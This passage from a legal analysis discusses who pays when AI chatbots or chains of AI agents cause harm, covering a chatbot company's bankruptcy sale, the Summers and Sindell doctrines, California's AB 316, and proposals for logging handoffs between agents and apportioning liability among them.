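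The notice describes a sale "free and clear" of claims, as far as the law allows. Someone harmed by the app before the sale may therefore be unable to sue the new owner and would have to claim a share of whatever money is left. The two bids total at least $52 million, but secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy are usually paid first. If company A in the example paid 20 cents on the dollar, a victim under *Sindell* would get $100,000 of A's $500,000 share, and $600,000 in all. Under *Summers*, B and C would have to pay the missing $400,000. It therefore matters to families whether a solvent supplier like Google is jointly liable.

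The sale will also move adult users' chat histories to the new owner, but not the accounts and data of users under 18. The announcement leaves open who will keep those records, which a family in Garcia's position would need as evidence.

The component maker may have changed too. To save money, Character Technologies had begun to adapt open-weight models, which anyone can download, instead of developing its own. For someone harmed in 2026, the relevant supplier might be a company not mentioned in any of the lawsuits.

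### Chains that no human chose

Anita Srinivasan, a law student writing on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, argues that all these rules assume a single agent. In her example, company X's agent hands a task to company Y's agent, which calls company Z's, and the combination causes harm. The law on components assumes that a manufacturer chose the parts, but here one agent picked the others while the task was running. The law on employers and their agents assumes that someone authorised the act, but nobody authorised this team. Joint liability could apply in theory, she writes, but without a record of each handoff the victim can't show which agent caused the harm.

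She is right about components, but her objection to AB 316 is weaker. She says it doesn't specify which of the three companies loses the autonomy defence, but its wording covers any defendant who developed, modified or used the AI that allegedly caused the harm. If the victim sues all three on that basis, none of them can use that defence.

She is only partly right about joint liability. In the dosing example, the dropped unit and the guess both pass the ordinary test, so a court can hold the pharmacy and the dosing company jointly liable without any special doctrine. If the logs were missing, the rule from *Summers* might still help, since the California court created it for a victim who couldn't prove who had hit him.

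But *Summers* requires the victim to find the possible culprits and show that each was at fault, and both are difficult without records. The company that runs the first agent may not know which other agents that agent called. Careful companies also have a selfish reason to want good records. The model company in the dosing example can use logs to show that it did nothing wrong, but without them it might have to defend itself in a lawsuit over a mistake that two other companies made.

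Srinivasan proposes compulsory records of every handoff, verifiable identities for agents, and a law on how to divide liability. She offers three options for that law: joint and several liability, shares based on fault, or a presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible.

The presumption would work well in the dosing example if the pharmacy's chatbot counts as the coordinator. The family could sue one identifiable company, and that company could recover part of the money from the dosing company. It would also encourage developers to be careful about which agents theirs can call. But it could be very hard on a small developer whose agent relies on much larger suppliers. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin, summarising an article by Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh, notes that large AI providers impose standard contracts that disclaim responsibility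 for what happens through their services. Such a contract can't normally stop an injured child's family from suing the provider, but it may stop the small developer from recovering the provider's share. The presumption would therefore need a rule limiting these disclaimers between companies.

The presumption also doesn't help someone who used three chatbots separately, because no agent coordinated them. Joint liability gives that person the best chance of full payment, while shares based on probability treat the companies more fairly. A legislature could combine the two by requiring each company to pay its own share first and the solvent companies to then cover an insolvent company's share up to a limit. If the limit were half of a company's own share and A were insolvent, B would pay $450,000 and C $300,000, so the victim would receive $750,000.
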